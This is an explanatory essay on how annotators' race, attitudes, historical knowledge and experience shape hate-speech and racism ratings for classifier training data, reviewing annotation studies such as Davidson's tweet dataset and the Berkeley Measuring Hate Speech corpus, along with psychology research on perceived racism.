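# How annotators' identity and experience shape hate-speech ratings

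## How text is labelled as hate speech

Hate speech has no agreed definition, though most definitions cover language that attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group, such as a race, a religion or a sex. Britain, Canada and France ban some of it, the United States protects it under the First Amendment, and social media companies write their own rules. These companies receive far more text than their staff can read, so they rely on classifiers, which are programs that learn to sort text from examples people have already sorted. Annotators supply these examples by reading texts and giving each one a label or a rating. They often disagree about the same text, and part of the disagreement is related to their identity, beliefs and experiences, and to what they know about the person who wrote it.

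### One post from sampling to classifier

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, built a collection of labelled tweets that researchers were still reusing in 2026. They searched Twitter for posts containing words from Hatebase, a list of words that internet users had identified as hate speech. They found posts by 33,458 users, who had written 85.4 million tweets in total. From these they drew a random sample of about 25,000 that contained a word on the list. In one, the user asked, "Why no boycott of racist 'redskins'?", and urged the American football team of that name to change its name.

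The tweet then went to workers on CrowdFlower, a website that paid people for small online tasks. They saw a definition of hate speech (language that expresses hatred towards a group, or that aims to derogate, humiliate or insult its members) and a paragraph of explanation. The instructions warned them that one word, however offensive, does not make a tweet hate speech. At least three workers put each tweet into one of three categories: hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The tweet received the label most of its workers chose, a method called majority vote, which discards the minority's readings.

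Most of the workers who saw the "redskins" tweet labelled it hate speech. Davidson and colleagues thought this was wrong, because the writer was objecting to racism, and suspected that the workers had skimmed the tweet. The label stayed in the data, so when the classifier they trained on the 24,802 labelled tweets put this one in the merely offensive category, that counted as an error. The classifier put almost 40% of the tweets labelled hate speech in other categories. Some of these were real errors and some, like this one, were doubtful labels, but the score does not distinguish between them.

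The final labels also don't show how often the workers disagreed. A majority labelled 5% of the tweets hate speech, but the workers were unanimous on only 1.3% of all tweets, about a quarter of that group. A majority labelled 76% offensive language, and the workers were unanimous on 53%, roughly seven in ten of that group.

*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate-speech datasets in 36 languages. Dataset creators used keywords to pick texts for 73 of them. They settled disagreements between annotators by simple majority in 48 datasets, brought in extra annotators in another 27, and discarded the disputed texts in nine. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 English-language datasets and found that three to five annotators per text was the norm.

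### Where the labels go

For most of the past decade the best-known use was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, report that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that the New York Times and other publishers built it into their comment systems. Some developers of language models removed text it flagged from their training data, and many researchers used it to grade what finished models wrote. Its scores do not measure public opinion. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Deepak Kumar and colleagues asked 17,280 people to rate 20 comments each. When Perspective gave a comment a 90% chance of being toxic, only half of the participants agreed. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement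 and Transition Period*, the service ends on December 31, 2026.

Guardrails, the classifiers that screen what people ask a language model and what it answers, also need labelled text. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a dataset in which 10,647 items fall into a single unsafe category. Hate speech, discrimination and harassment account for 2,259 of these, more than any other category. A core team of 20 to 30 long-term annotators labelled the dataset. The Polish-language classifier in *Bielik Guard* (2026) trains on the percentage of annotators who chose each category. For testing, its developers need a yes or no, so they count a text as hate if at least 60% of annotators labelled it that way.

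Social media companies are handing content review to AI. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported that AI was doing half of Meta's content review in June 2026. By November, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Meta employees were complaining to the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers, a figure that depends on someone having decided the right answer for each post.

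### Four different questions

Studies of annotators ask different questions about a text, such as whether it is offensive, toxic, racist or hate speech. Offensiveness is a reader's own reaction. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Racism is prejudice about race, whether or not the reader minds it. Hate speech also includes attacks on groups not defined by race, and studies that ask about it usually give annotators a definition.

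If someone posts that Asians are natural high achievers, a reader might find this inoffensive, since it sounds like praise, and not toxic, since nobody would leave a conversation over it. The same reader might still call it racist, because it assigns a trait to people by race. Whether it is hate speech depends on the definition. Röttger and colleagues gave some of their annotators a short definition that required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group, which this post would not meet. *Subjective Isms?* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat, 2024) discusses this stereotype and includes subtle stereotyping in hate speech, so the post would count as hate speech under its definition.

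Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured the correlation between how racist and how offensive annotators found the same posts. Annotators rated how racist each post was and, separately, answered "How toxic/hateful/disrespectful or offensive does this post seem to you?" The second question mixes several ideas. The researchers averaged its ratings with those from a version about how the post might seem to anyone, and called the result offensiveness. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. For example, if three annotators score 1, 2 and 3 on an attitude scale and rate a post 2, 4 and 3, r is 0.5. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one set that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for, here a quarter.

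Ratings of offensiveness and racism correlated at 0.80 for posts that expressed prejudice against Black people, and at 0.41 for posts in African American English (AAE), the varieties of US English common among, but not limited to, Black speakers. For posts with swearing the correlation was 0.31, so the two ratings shared only about a tenth of their variation. One of the swearing posts complained about mosquito bites, which could offend someone who saw nothing racist in it.

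A finding about who takes offence at swearing or dialect is weak evidence about who would call the same text racist. The same caution applies to toxicity scores. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test that compared Perspective's toxicity scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgments of political incivility. The best F1 score at any cut-off was 0.33. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and equals 1 for a perfect match. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), however, expects the sources of disagreement to be broadly similar in toxicity and hate-speech tasks because the tasks overlap. That may well hold for blatant attacks, where most rating questions would get similar answers, but it is a less safe assumption for borderline texts.

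The layout of the questions matters too. Davidson and colleagues made workers choose one category per tweet, and the workers tended to label racist and homophobic terms as hate speech and sexist ones as offensive language. Kern and colleagues judged this single choice too restrictive. For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), they had the same tweets labelled using several layouts and trained separate models on the labels from each. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which seven language models, instead of people, labelled 3,000 of the tweets using 12 versions of the task. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus from the University of California, Berkeley departs furthest from the single choice. According to *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), its annotators answer ten graded questions about each comment and a yes-or-no question on hate speech. A statistical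 model then combines the graded answers into one score, correcting for how lenient or severe each annotator is.

### Asking for an opinion or for the application of a rule

Annotation tasks also differ in whether annotators are asked to give their own judgment or to apply a written rule. Röttger and colleagues call the first kind descriptive and the second prescriptive. A researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful needs descriptive annotation, while a company that wants a classifier to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive annotation.

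To show the contrast, they gave 200 of Davidson's tweets to three groups of UK-based annotators, each with ten men and ten women. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to decide whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group got the prescriptive question with only the two-part definition above.

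| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance. Agreement among these annotators was 73.9%, but chance alone would have produced about 67%, given how often they gave each answer. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that also suits rating scales, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If pairs of annotators disagree 20% of the time and chance would produce 50% disagreement, alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 0.6. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

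The control group, who were asked to be objective and given a one-sentence definition, agreed with each other no more than the people asked for their opinions did. Agreement rose only with the detailed guidelines. The absolute figures probably understate agreement on ordinary posts, since Röttger and colleagues chose only tweets that Davidson's workers had disagreed about. High agreement shows that people applied a rule consistently, but not that the rule was a good one.

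Under descriptive instructions, disagreement between annotators may reflect a real difference in belief, which the researcher wants to record, or a slip, and the label does not show which. Under prescriptive instructions, it means that somebody misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap. A difference between Black and white annotators is therefore a finding under descriptive instructions but a fault to trace under prescriptive ones. Many datasets fit neither description. Röttger and colleagues include Davidson's among them, because its workers had a definition to follow, but applying it required judgments about matters such as the writer's intent.

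Cercas Curry and colleagues object to treating hate speech as a matter of opinion. In their view, offence is personal, but racism and sexism rest on stereotypes shared across a culture, so whether a text contains one does not depend on the reader. They object that descriptive annotation gives equal weight to people who recognise a racist stereotype and people who miss it, and they recommend separate labels for offence and for racism or sexism. Their argument is persuasive for the racism and hate-speech questions but does not apply to the offensiveness question. It also requires someone to define the shared norm, and they concede that a complete rule may be impossible to write and that it is probably impossible to find annotators who can recognise every case.

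### What researchers record about annotators

An annotator's identity, attitudes and lived experience are different things, so a study that measures one has not measured the others. Identity means the social categories people report, such as race or gender. An attitude is a belief that a questionnaire measures, for instance by asking how strongly someone agrees that discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States. Lived experience is what has happened to a person, such as being a target of racist abuse.

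Race is a poor stand-in for racial attitudes. Among the 641 participants in Sap and colleagues' larger survey, being Black rather than white had a correlation of −0.19 with scores on a scale of racist beliefs, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. Being conservative rather than liberal had a correlation of 0.70 with the same scores, which accounts for about half. Sap and colleagues class political leaning as an identity, but on these figures it is much more like an attitude. Experience also varies within small groups. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in several languages, records whether its annotators have themselves been targets of toxic language. Of the 16 who answered, 11 said never and two said extensively. One of those two worked on the Turkish comments with two colleagues who had never been targets.

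When researchers compare groups of annotators, they usually report either a standardised difference or an odds ratio. The standardised difference, d, is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of ratings within the groups. If women rate a post 3.6 on average and men 3.2, with a standard deviation of 1, d is 0.4. The two groups' ratings would still overlap heavily. If the ratings are bell-shaped, a randomly chosen woman would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen man about 61% of the time. An odds ratio suits yes-or-no labels. If 60 of 100 people in one group call a post hateful, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If another group splits 50 to 50, its odds are 1, and the odds ratio is 1.5. The first group is only 1.2 times as likely to apply the label, so an odds ratio can make the gap between groups sound larger than it is.

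Most datasets do not allow such comparisons. Wang and colleagues surveyed 135 and found that 78 report nothing about who the annotators were. Age is reported in 33, gender in 33, race or ethnicity in 16, and political leaning in three. Only seven report the annotators' prior experience, which includes familiarity with the subject or with social media and experience of online abuse. Perspective API also lacks public information about its annotators. Hartmann and colleagues point out that outsiders can measure its tendency to over-flag African American English but cannot tell whether this happened because of who the annotators were, what instructions they had or which texts they saw.

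Few datasets record the characteristics of individual annotators, but some that do are large. *Are we chasing ghosts?* uses four of them. One, by Kumar and colleagues, covers more than 100,000 comments and records ten annotator characteristics. The two DICES datasets, which concern the safety of language-model responses, have far fewer texts but more than ten times as many annotators per text.

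## What psychologists found about who perceives racism

A dataset that records annotators' race can show that groups rate differently but not why. Psychologists in the United States have looked for the cause by asking Black and white people about incidents, policies and national trends, and sometimes about online material. On average, Black participants perceive more racism. *Group-based Differences in Perceptions of Racism* (Carter and Murphy, 2015) reviews this research and cites a 2012 survey in which 53% of Black respondents and 17% of white respondents called discrimination against minorities a critical issue.

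Norton and Sommers asked Black and white participants to estimate how much discrimination each group had faced in each decade from the 1950s to the 2000s. Both groups thought that discrimination against Black people had fallen. Black participants thought it was still fairly common, while white participants thought it had nearly disappeared by the 2000s and that discrimination against white people had overtaken it.

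People's opinions about racism in a whole country only roughly predict how they will judge one remark. When researchers ask about single acts, the gap between groups depends heavily on how blatant the act is.

### Blatant acts, subtle acts and standards of comparison

Carter and Murphy argue that Black observers have a lower threshold for racism than white observers, meaning that they need less evidence before they call an act racist. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about ambiguous acts, rather than clear ones such as racial slurs. In Carter and Murphy's example, a white passenger boards a bus and stands despite a free seat next to a Black passenger. The white passenger may be avoiding the Black passenger, or may be getting off at the next stop.

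Sommers and Norton tested this in 2006 by asking white and minority participants which traits and behaviours on a list described a white racist. The groups agreed on blatant items, such as discouraging children from playing with Black children. Minority participants were much more likely to include subtle items, such as feeling anxious around Black people. *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation* reports a similar pattern. White participants saw less harm than Black participants in an ambiguous case of cultural appropriation involving literature, but the groups saw similar harm in an overt case, a party themed on another culture.

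The pattern also appears among professionals. Carter and Murphy describe Quintanilla's research on US judges deciding whether Black workers' discrimination claims could go forward. Under a new standard, judges had to use their common sense about whether discrimination was a plausible cause. White judges dismissed more of the claims than Black judges did, particularly when the claims were ambiguous. The standard was about as loose as the short definition that Röttger and colleagues gave their annotators, who disagreed when they applied it.

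Carter and Murphy offer two reasons for the different thresholds. Black people have more practice recognising racism and good reason to spot it early, because they or people close to them may be targeted next. White people have a motive to give other white people the benefit of the doubt, because an accusation of racism reflects on their group.

White people and minorities also measure racial progress against different standards. Eibach and Ehrlinger (2006) asked some participants to write an essay about conditions for minorities before the civil rights movement, and others to write about a society that fulfilled Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. These participants, and a control group that wrote nothing, then judged how much progress the country had made towards racial equality. In the control group, white participants answered much like the white participants who had written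 about the past, and minority participants answered more like the minority participants who had written about the ideal. If annotators apply these standards to texts, a mildly demeaning joke will seem more serious to someone who compares it with equal respect than to someone who compares it with segregation. This is a guess, because Eibach and Ehrlinger asked only about national progress.

### The Marley hypothesis

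Differences in knowledge could also produce the gap. In *The Marley Hypothesis*, Nelson, Adams and Salter (2013) proposed that white Americans perceive less racism today partly because they know less about past racism. According to Live Science's *Knowledge of History May Change How You View Racism*, the participants were 199 students of European descent at a midwestern university and 74 students of African descent at two historically Black universities.

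The lead researcher's doctoral dissertation, Nelson (2010), *The Role of Knowledge of Racist History and Identity*, describes the method in detail and reports a slightly larger sample of 230 white and 79 Black students. On Nelson's earlier quiz about racist history, someone who assumed that every alleged incident had happened would have scored well without knowing any history. The new quiz therefore mixed 11 true statements about racism with five plausible but false ones. One true statement was that the Supreme Court had ruled that Dred Scott, an enslaved man who sued for his freedom, was property and could not sue. An invented one was that Paul Ferguson was shot outside his Alabama home for trying to integrate professional football. Students marked each statement true or false and rated their certainty from 1 (guessing) to 5 (certain).

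Nelson scored the answers with signal detection theory, a method for separating two things that ordinary test scores mix together: how well people can tell a signal from noise, and how readily they say that they have noticed one. The real events were the signal and the invented ones the noise. A real event marked true was a hit, and an invented event marked true was a false alarm. Either counted only if the student's certainty was at least 3, which screened out guesses. The score, called d′ ("d-prime"), is

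d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A student who accepts 84% of the real events and 84% of the invented ones has a d′ of 0, because saying "true" to nearly everything shows no knowledge. A student who accepts 84% of the real events and 16% of the invented ones has a d′ of about 2.

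| | Black students | White students |
|---|---|---|
| Real racist events accepted | 75% | 50% |
| Invented racist events accepted | 30% | 31% |
| Average d′ | 1.44 | 0.62 |

The Black students recognised more of the real events and were no more likely to believe the invented ones. This is evidence against the idea that they simply assumed racism everywhere, but it is weak. The test had only five false statements, and one of them, that fewer than 200 Black people were lynched between 1870 and 1970, understates racism. A student inclined to suspect racism would have correctly rejected that statement even without knowing the history.

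Nelson asked students to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how large a part racism played in 14 cases. Nine were policies or states of affairs that Nelson called systemic, such as racial profiling by police and high poverty among minorities. The other five were isolated incidents, such as a restaurant server who attends to all the white customers before the only person of colour. Black students averaged 5.31 on the systemic cases and white students 3.76, a standardised difference (d) of about 1.4. On the isolated incidents the averages were 5.86 and 4.87, a d of about 0.8. The two types are not always easy to separate. Nelson counted an estate agent who shows a Black client homes only in poor neighbourhoods as an isolated incident, while a 2008 experiment by Adams and colleagues used almost the same story, with a Mexican American client, as an example of structural racism.

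Finally, Nelson ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether the link between two things shrinks once a third is held constant. Being Black rather than white predicted perceived systemic racism with a standardised coefficient of 0.53. When Nelson added the quiz score to the model, the coefficient fell to 0.43, so historical knowledge accounted for about a fifth of the gap. For isolated incidents, which are closer to what annotators read, the coefficient fell from 0.36 to 0.27. Knowledge accounted for about a quarter of that gap, leaving about three-quarters unexplained.

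The calculation also does not show that knowing more about the history of racism causes people to perceive more of it. Students who already see a lot of racism may read more about its history. Many historically Black universities require courses in African American studies, so the difference in knowledge may partly reflect where the students were enrolled.

### Replications and history lessons

Bonam, Nair Das and colleagues (2019), in *Ignoring History, Denying Racism*, dealt with the enrolment problem by recruiting Black and white students at one racially diverse university. The white students again knew less about past racism, and this helped explain why they perceived less systemic racism. Strickhouser and colleagues (2018), in *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism*, ran two replications at another institution in another region. The difference in knowledge between Black and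 white participants was far smaller than in the earlier studies and not statistically significant, so it could not explain a gap in perception. Strickhouser and colleagues suggest that region or institution may matter.

In a later test, *Perceptions of racism in voter suppression*, Rojas Melo Silva, Salter and Bonam (2025) gave 205 Black and white participants a quiz on the history of voting rights. Knowledge of this history helped explain the racial gap in perceived racism when participants identified strongly with their racial group.

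The link between knowledge and perception also appears among people of the same race. In Nelson's sample, the correlation between quiz scores and perceived racism was 0.20 to 0.35 within each racial group, so quiz scores accounted for 4% to 12% of the variation in perceived racism. Zell and Lesick (2022), in *Ignorance of History and Political Differences in Perception of Racism*, surveyed 463 white Americans and found that Republicans knew less about past racism than Democrats and perceived less racism in the present. Dolan (2022), in *Ignorance of history may partly explain why Republicans perceive less racism*, reports that knowledge helped explain why Republicans and Democrats judged individual incidents differently. Zell told Dolan that the studies could not show causation because the researchers had not changed what anyone knew.

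Other researchers have tested whether teaching people history changes how they perceive racism. In an experiment described in Nelson's dissertation, white participants read about the Tuskegee study, in which the US government left Black men's syphilis untreated, and about the FBI's illegal intimidation of Black leaders. They then found a new conspiracy against Black Americans more plausible than participants who had read about Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair, or had read nothing, did. Bonam and colleagues taught people the history of US housing policy and found that they acknowledged more systemic racism than a control group did. In Fang and White's (2020) survey experiment on two nationally representative samples, historical information increased belief in structural causes of racial inequality, most of all among white Republicans and independents.

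These experiments make it likely that knowledge has some causal effect, but they mostly concern beliefs about systems rather than judgments of a remark. In a second study, with 243 participants, Rojas Melo Silva and colleagues taught one group about racism in voting policy and compared it with a control group. The lesson lowered perceived racism, rather than raising it, among white participants who identified strongly with being white.

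### Motives to see racism or to overlook it

Unlike ignorance, a wish to protect one's group can explain why a history lesson would lower perceived racism. Nelson also found signs of such a wish. White students who took more pride in their racial group tended to perceive less systemic racism (a correlation of −0.22), while Black students who took more pride tended to perceive more (0.29). For isolated incidents, both correlations were close to zero.

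According to Carter and Murphy, Unzueta and Lowery tested the motive by having white participants describe the best parts of themselves, an exercise that makes criticism less threatening. These participants were more willing than others to acknowledge structural racism, but no more willing to acknowledge racism in individuals. This suggests the motive matters less for annotators, who mostly read remarks by individuals. However, Nelson describes a similar experiment by Adams and colleagues in which the exercise made white participants see more racism in both hypothetical incidents and real policies, and reduced or removed the racial gap.

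Motives could also explain why people react most strongly when their own group is the target. In *A Tale of Two Tweets*, Black and white participants judged people who had once posted a tweet insulting Black people or white people. Black participants favored harsher consequences for the writer of an anti-Black tweet than white participants did, scoring 4.64 to 3.62. For an anti-white tweet, Black participants scored 3.24 and white participants 3.36. Black participants were therefore harsher only about tweets aimed at Black people. Politics is unlikely to explain this difference, since the analysis held political leaning constant. Past experience as a target would produce the same result, however.

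### Party photographs and memes

Brendesha Tynes and Suzanne Markoe studied colour-blind racial attitudes, the belief that race does not or should not matter. In a 2010 study excerpted by The Society Pages, they showed 217 African American and European American college students photographs of parties where guests dressed and acted as racial caricatures, of the kind that circulated on Facebook and MySpace. *Color-blind racial ideology linked to racism, both online and offline* (2010) reports that white students were more likely not to be offended, as were students with strongly colour-blind attitudes. Recording only the students' race would therefore have missed part of the explanation for their reactions.

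Reactions to Tynes and Markoe's photographs differed by race, even though the photographs were not subtle, whereas the cultural appropriation study found similar judgments of a themed party across races. Tynes and Markoe looked at whether students were bothered, while the other researchers asked how much harm the act did to a community. The two results are hard to compare because a person may see the harm without taking offence.

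Some students also gave different answers to different audiences. Tynes told the University of Illinois that white students expressed mild approval of the photographs to their friends, or avoided mentioning race, while some of them admitted in private that the image was racist or made them angry. Annotators usually work alone and anonymously, which should bring their answers closer to the private reaction, although they still know that a researcher will read them.

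Williams, Oliver and colleagues (2016), in *Racial microaggressions and perceptions of Internet memes*, studied memes that convey racial microaggressions (small, often unintended slights). Racial groups agreed on whether a meme was offensive but differed on how offensive it was. The form of the question can therefore determine whether a gap appears. Suppose one group's ratings of a meme average 6 out of 7 and another's average 4.5, and nearly everyone would call anything above 3 offensive. A yes-or-no question would miss the 1.5-point gap that the scale shows. If a milder meme averaged 3.5 in one group and 2 in the other, the same gap would produce opposite labels.

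### What each explanation predicts about an annotator

The explanations lead to different predictions about who will give a text a high racism rating. For example, a post might read, "If you can't pass a simple test, you shouldn't get to vote," without mentioning race.

If knowledge matters, annotators who know that southern states once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting will rate the post as more racist than annotators who do not, whatever their race. Teaching the others this history should raise their ratings. Historical knowledge should make little difference to ratings of a post containing a slur, because annotators can recognise a slur without it.

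If motivation shapes ratings, white annotators who identify strongly with being white should give lower ratings, especially when a post seems to implicate white people in general. Teaching them about literacy tests might do nothing or lower their ratings further. Black annotators who identify strongly with being Black should give higher ratings than those who do not.

If attitudes shape ratings, annotators would differ according to what they believe about race today. Someone who thinks race no longer affects people's chances would read the post as a remark about competence, even if they know the history.

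If experience matters, people who have faced racism should recognise veiled racism sooner than people of the same race who have not. Most studies in this area use race as a stand-in for experience, so they support this prediction only indirectly.

Each explanation can produce the same average gap between Black and white annotators, so researchers cannot distinguish between the explanations using a dataset that records only race. They need to compare annotators of the same race who differ in knowledge, attitudes or experience.

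### Ideology and mood

Most of this research is about why white people perceive so little racism. *The Social Construction of Racism in the United States* (Kaufmann, 2021), a political scientist's report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, instead examines why Americans perceive as much racism as they do. In surveys, racist attitudes have declined for decades, but concern about racism has risen since about 2014. Kaufmann attributes the rise largely to ideology and the media, and concludes that as much as half of reported racism may reflect people's ideology or psychology.

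In one of Kaufmann's surveys, eight in ten of the 801 Black respondents falsely believed that police shootings kill more young Black men than traffic accidents do. Among them, 81% of Biden voters and 53% of Trump voters believed this. In another survey, 53% of white Biden voters and 15% of white Trump voters did. Education made no significant difference.

Reports of personal experience also varied with politics and mood. Black Biden voters were twice as likely to report experiencing racism at least monthly under Trump as under Obama (42% against 21%), while Black Trump voters reported similar amounts under both. People of either race who felt sad or anxious at least half the time reported about 20 percentage points more racism or discrimination than others. Kaufmann also cites experiments in which people viewing a series of faces began to call milder ones threatening as researchers gradually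 made threatening faces rarer. An annotator who rarely sees blatant racism might likewise begin to label milder posts as racist, so ratings might depend partly on the mix of texts in the batch.

There are good replies to the claims about personal experience. Experiencing more racism may make people more liberal, and may make them sadder. Kaufmann concedes that both are possible but considers them less likely than the reverse. Nelson's dissertation cites several studies that link perceived discrimination to depression, as we would expect if discrimination hurts people. The comparison between presidents also rests on only 64 Black Trump voters. When Kaufmann asked how often people experienced racism, without naming a president, he found almost no partisan difference among Black voters: 32% of Biden voters and 30% of Trump voters said at least monthly. He reads the contrast as evidence that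 naming a president prompts partisan answers.

Ideology can also lead people to perceive less racism against Black people but more racism of other kinds. Kaufmann reports that white Trump voters were nearly 20 percentage points more likely than white Clinton voters to say they had experienced at least a little racial discrimination.

The argument is stronger for annotation than for personal experience, because annotators rate the same text, while people who report different amounts of racism may have lived through different things. In Kaufmann's closest evidence, 32% of Black respondents said they would be offended by a white person saying "I don't notice people's race." The gap between liberals and conservatives was 13 points among Black respondents and 44 points among white respondents. *Historical Narratives and Political Behavior in the US* (Ramos-Toro and Voytas, 2024) found a similar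 pattern in beliefs about history. Its survey of 14,044 people showed marked ideological divisions, particularly among white respondents, and less pronounced differences between races. A project that recruits white annotators without regard to their politics could therefore get quite different ratings from one batch of recruits to the next.

### Why a gap does not show who is right

Suppose Black annotators call 40 of 100 posts racist and white annotators call 25 racist. The Black annotators may be better at recognising racism, require less evidence, or both. Signal detection could separate these possibilities, but only if someone knew which posts were racist. Nelson knew which historical events had happened, but nobody knows why the server in the restaurant story attended to the white customers first.

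Carter and Murphy cite the Marley study as evidence that Black people perceived racism more accurately. The study showed that they were more accurate about history. Students also rated present-day racism in 14 cases, but these had no right answers, so the study could not show which group judged them better. Knowing more history is a reason to trust someone's judgment of a post that alludes to that history, but it doesn't prove the judgment correct.

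When beliefs about the present can be checked against facts, no group is consistently more accurate. Kaufmann cites a 2019 study in which people estimated how many résumés a Black applicant must send to get one reply from an employer, if a white applicant must send ten. The correct answer was 15. Black respondents were not significantly more likely than white ones to overestimate. Republicans were closer on average (17) than Democrats (26), but white Democrats did better than white Republicans on Zell and Lesick's history quiz.

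Nelson objects that psychologists tend to treat high perceptions of racism as needing explanation, as though the white average were the natural baseline. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to treating the Black average as the baseline. People also vary within each group. Carter and Murphy note that minority group members who see the social order as legitimate perceive less prejudice against their own group, and that white people who dislike hierarchies between groups take minorities' discrimination claims more seriously.

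Part of the dispute is about what "racism" means. Carter and Murphy use a definition that includes unintentional exercises of power over a racial group, and they want white people to adopt a broader understanding of racism. Kaufmann thinks institutions have already stretched the concept too far. White annotators who pass over unintended slights are missing racism under the broader definition, while annotators who label those slights as racist are mistaken under a definition that requires hostile intent. More survey data will not settle which definition to use, so a project team has to choose one before it can count either group's ratings as errors.

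## The annotator's race

The psychological research suggests that Black annotators would rate texts as more racist than white annotators would, mostly when the texts are ambiguous. Three projects have compared ratings of real tweets and comments by annotators' race. In two of them, the average gap between groups was very small, although the groups disagreed sharply about some texts. In the third, researchers sorted comments by target group and found that annotators tended to react more strongly to comments about their own group.

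### Who rated what

In *Reconsidering Annotator Disagreement about Racist Language* (2021), Larimore, Kennedy and colleagues had 291 people rate 5,188 tweets about Black Americans, with at least five people rating each tweet. They found the tweets by searching for common hate-speech terms, the phrase "black girl magic" and other keywords. The annotators included students at one university and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. About 52% of the annotators were white. The researchers put nearly all the rest into a single "non-white" category because they had too few people to analyse each group separately, so the study cannot show how Black annotators in particular rated the tweets.

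The annotators rated each tweet's racial sentiment from −3 (very negative) to +3 (very positive), which is not the same as rating how racist it is. One tweet reported that a police officer had shot a 14-year-old Black boy who was playing with a BB gun. An annotator might rate this tweet very negative because the news is terrible, or neutral because the writer shows no hostility towards Black people.

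*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) compared three pools of annotators in the United States: people who identified as African American, people who identified as LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who identified as neither. The control pool was open to Asian and Latino annotators, for example, as well as white ones. A contractor recruited English speakers aged 18 to 35, tested them on 50 screening questions, explained any wrong answers, and kept the highest scorers. This process may have made the pools more alike, although the researchers kept ambiguous examples about the two identity groups out of the test.

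Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 comments from a defunct platform for commenting on news, for a total of 382,500 annotations. The researchers chose the comments so that a third mentioned Black people, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither. Annotators rated each comment's toxicity, using Jigsaw's definition, and said whether it was an identity attack, an insult, profanity or a threat.

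The third project is the Measuring Hate Speech corpus from Berkeley, which Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. Together, 11,143 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States rated 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The workers also reported their own race and said which groups each comment targeted.

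### Small gaps on average

White annotators in Larimore and colleagues' study rated the tweets 0.071 points more positively on a seven-point scale than non-white annotators did, equivalent to raising one rating in 14 by one point. The gap was statistically significant, but the researchers doubted that it substantially affected the annotations. A tweet's words and topics affected its rating far more than the annotator's race did.

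Goyal and colleagues also found small differences. The odds ratios below compare the control pool with each of the other two pools. A value under 1 means the control pool was less likely to apply the label.

| Label | Control vs African American pool | Control vs LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.986 (not significant) | 0.957 |
| Identity attack | 0.942 | 0.905 |
| Insult | 1.066 | 0.930 |
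| Profanity | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| Threat | 0.714 | 0.820 |

The African American pool and the control pool did not differ significantly on toxicity. African American annotators were slightly less likely than the control pool to call a comment an insult, but more likely to call it a threat, with odds about 1.4 times as high. Even this difference is small in practice because the label is rare. If the control pool called 1% of comments threats, the African American pool would call about 1.4% threats. The other differences are smaller still, and most reached statistical significance because each pool supplied 127,500 annotations.

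If race split annotators into two camps, agreement should be higher within each group than among all annotators. In Larimore and colleagues' data, this was true of white annotators (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44, compared with 0.39 for everyone) but not of non-white annotators (0.34). This may be because the non-white category combined Black, Asian and Latino annotators, who may not read a tweet about Black Americans in the same way.

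The Berkeley corpus has enough Black annotators to measure their agreement separately. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) calculated alpha for comments that targeted Black or white people. On whether a comment was hate speech, alpha was 0.65 among Black annotators and 0.69 among white annotators, so both groups agreed more among themselves than all annotators did together (0.54). On most of the other questions, the three figures were closer. On whether a comment was dehumanising, for example, all three were about 0.37.

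### The texts that divide annotators

A small average gap can hide large gaps in opposite directions. To look for these, Larimore and colleagues used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each tweet belongs to each group. For seven of the 12 topics it found, the gap between white and non-white annotators' ratings changed significantly as the topic took up more of the tweet.

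The researchers illustrated three of these topics with a tweet each:

| Tweet | White average | Non-white average |
|---|---|---|
| A meeting about police who detained a Black man cleaning outside his home | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| A Martin Luther King quotation about forgiveness, offered as a thought for Lent | 2 | 0 |
| A white person describes trying to fight white supremacy and asks not to take "friendly fire" | 0 | 2 |

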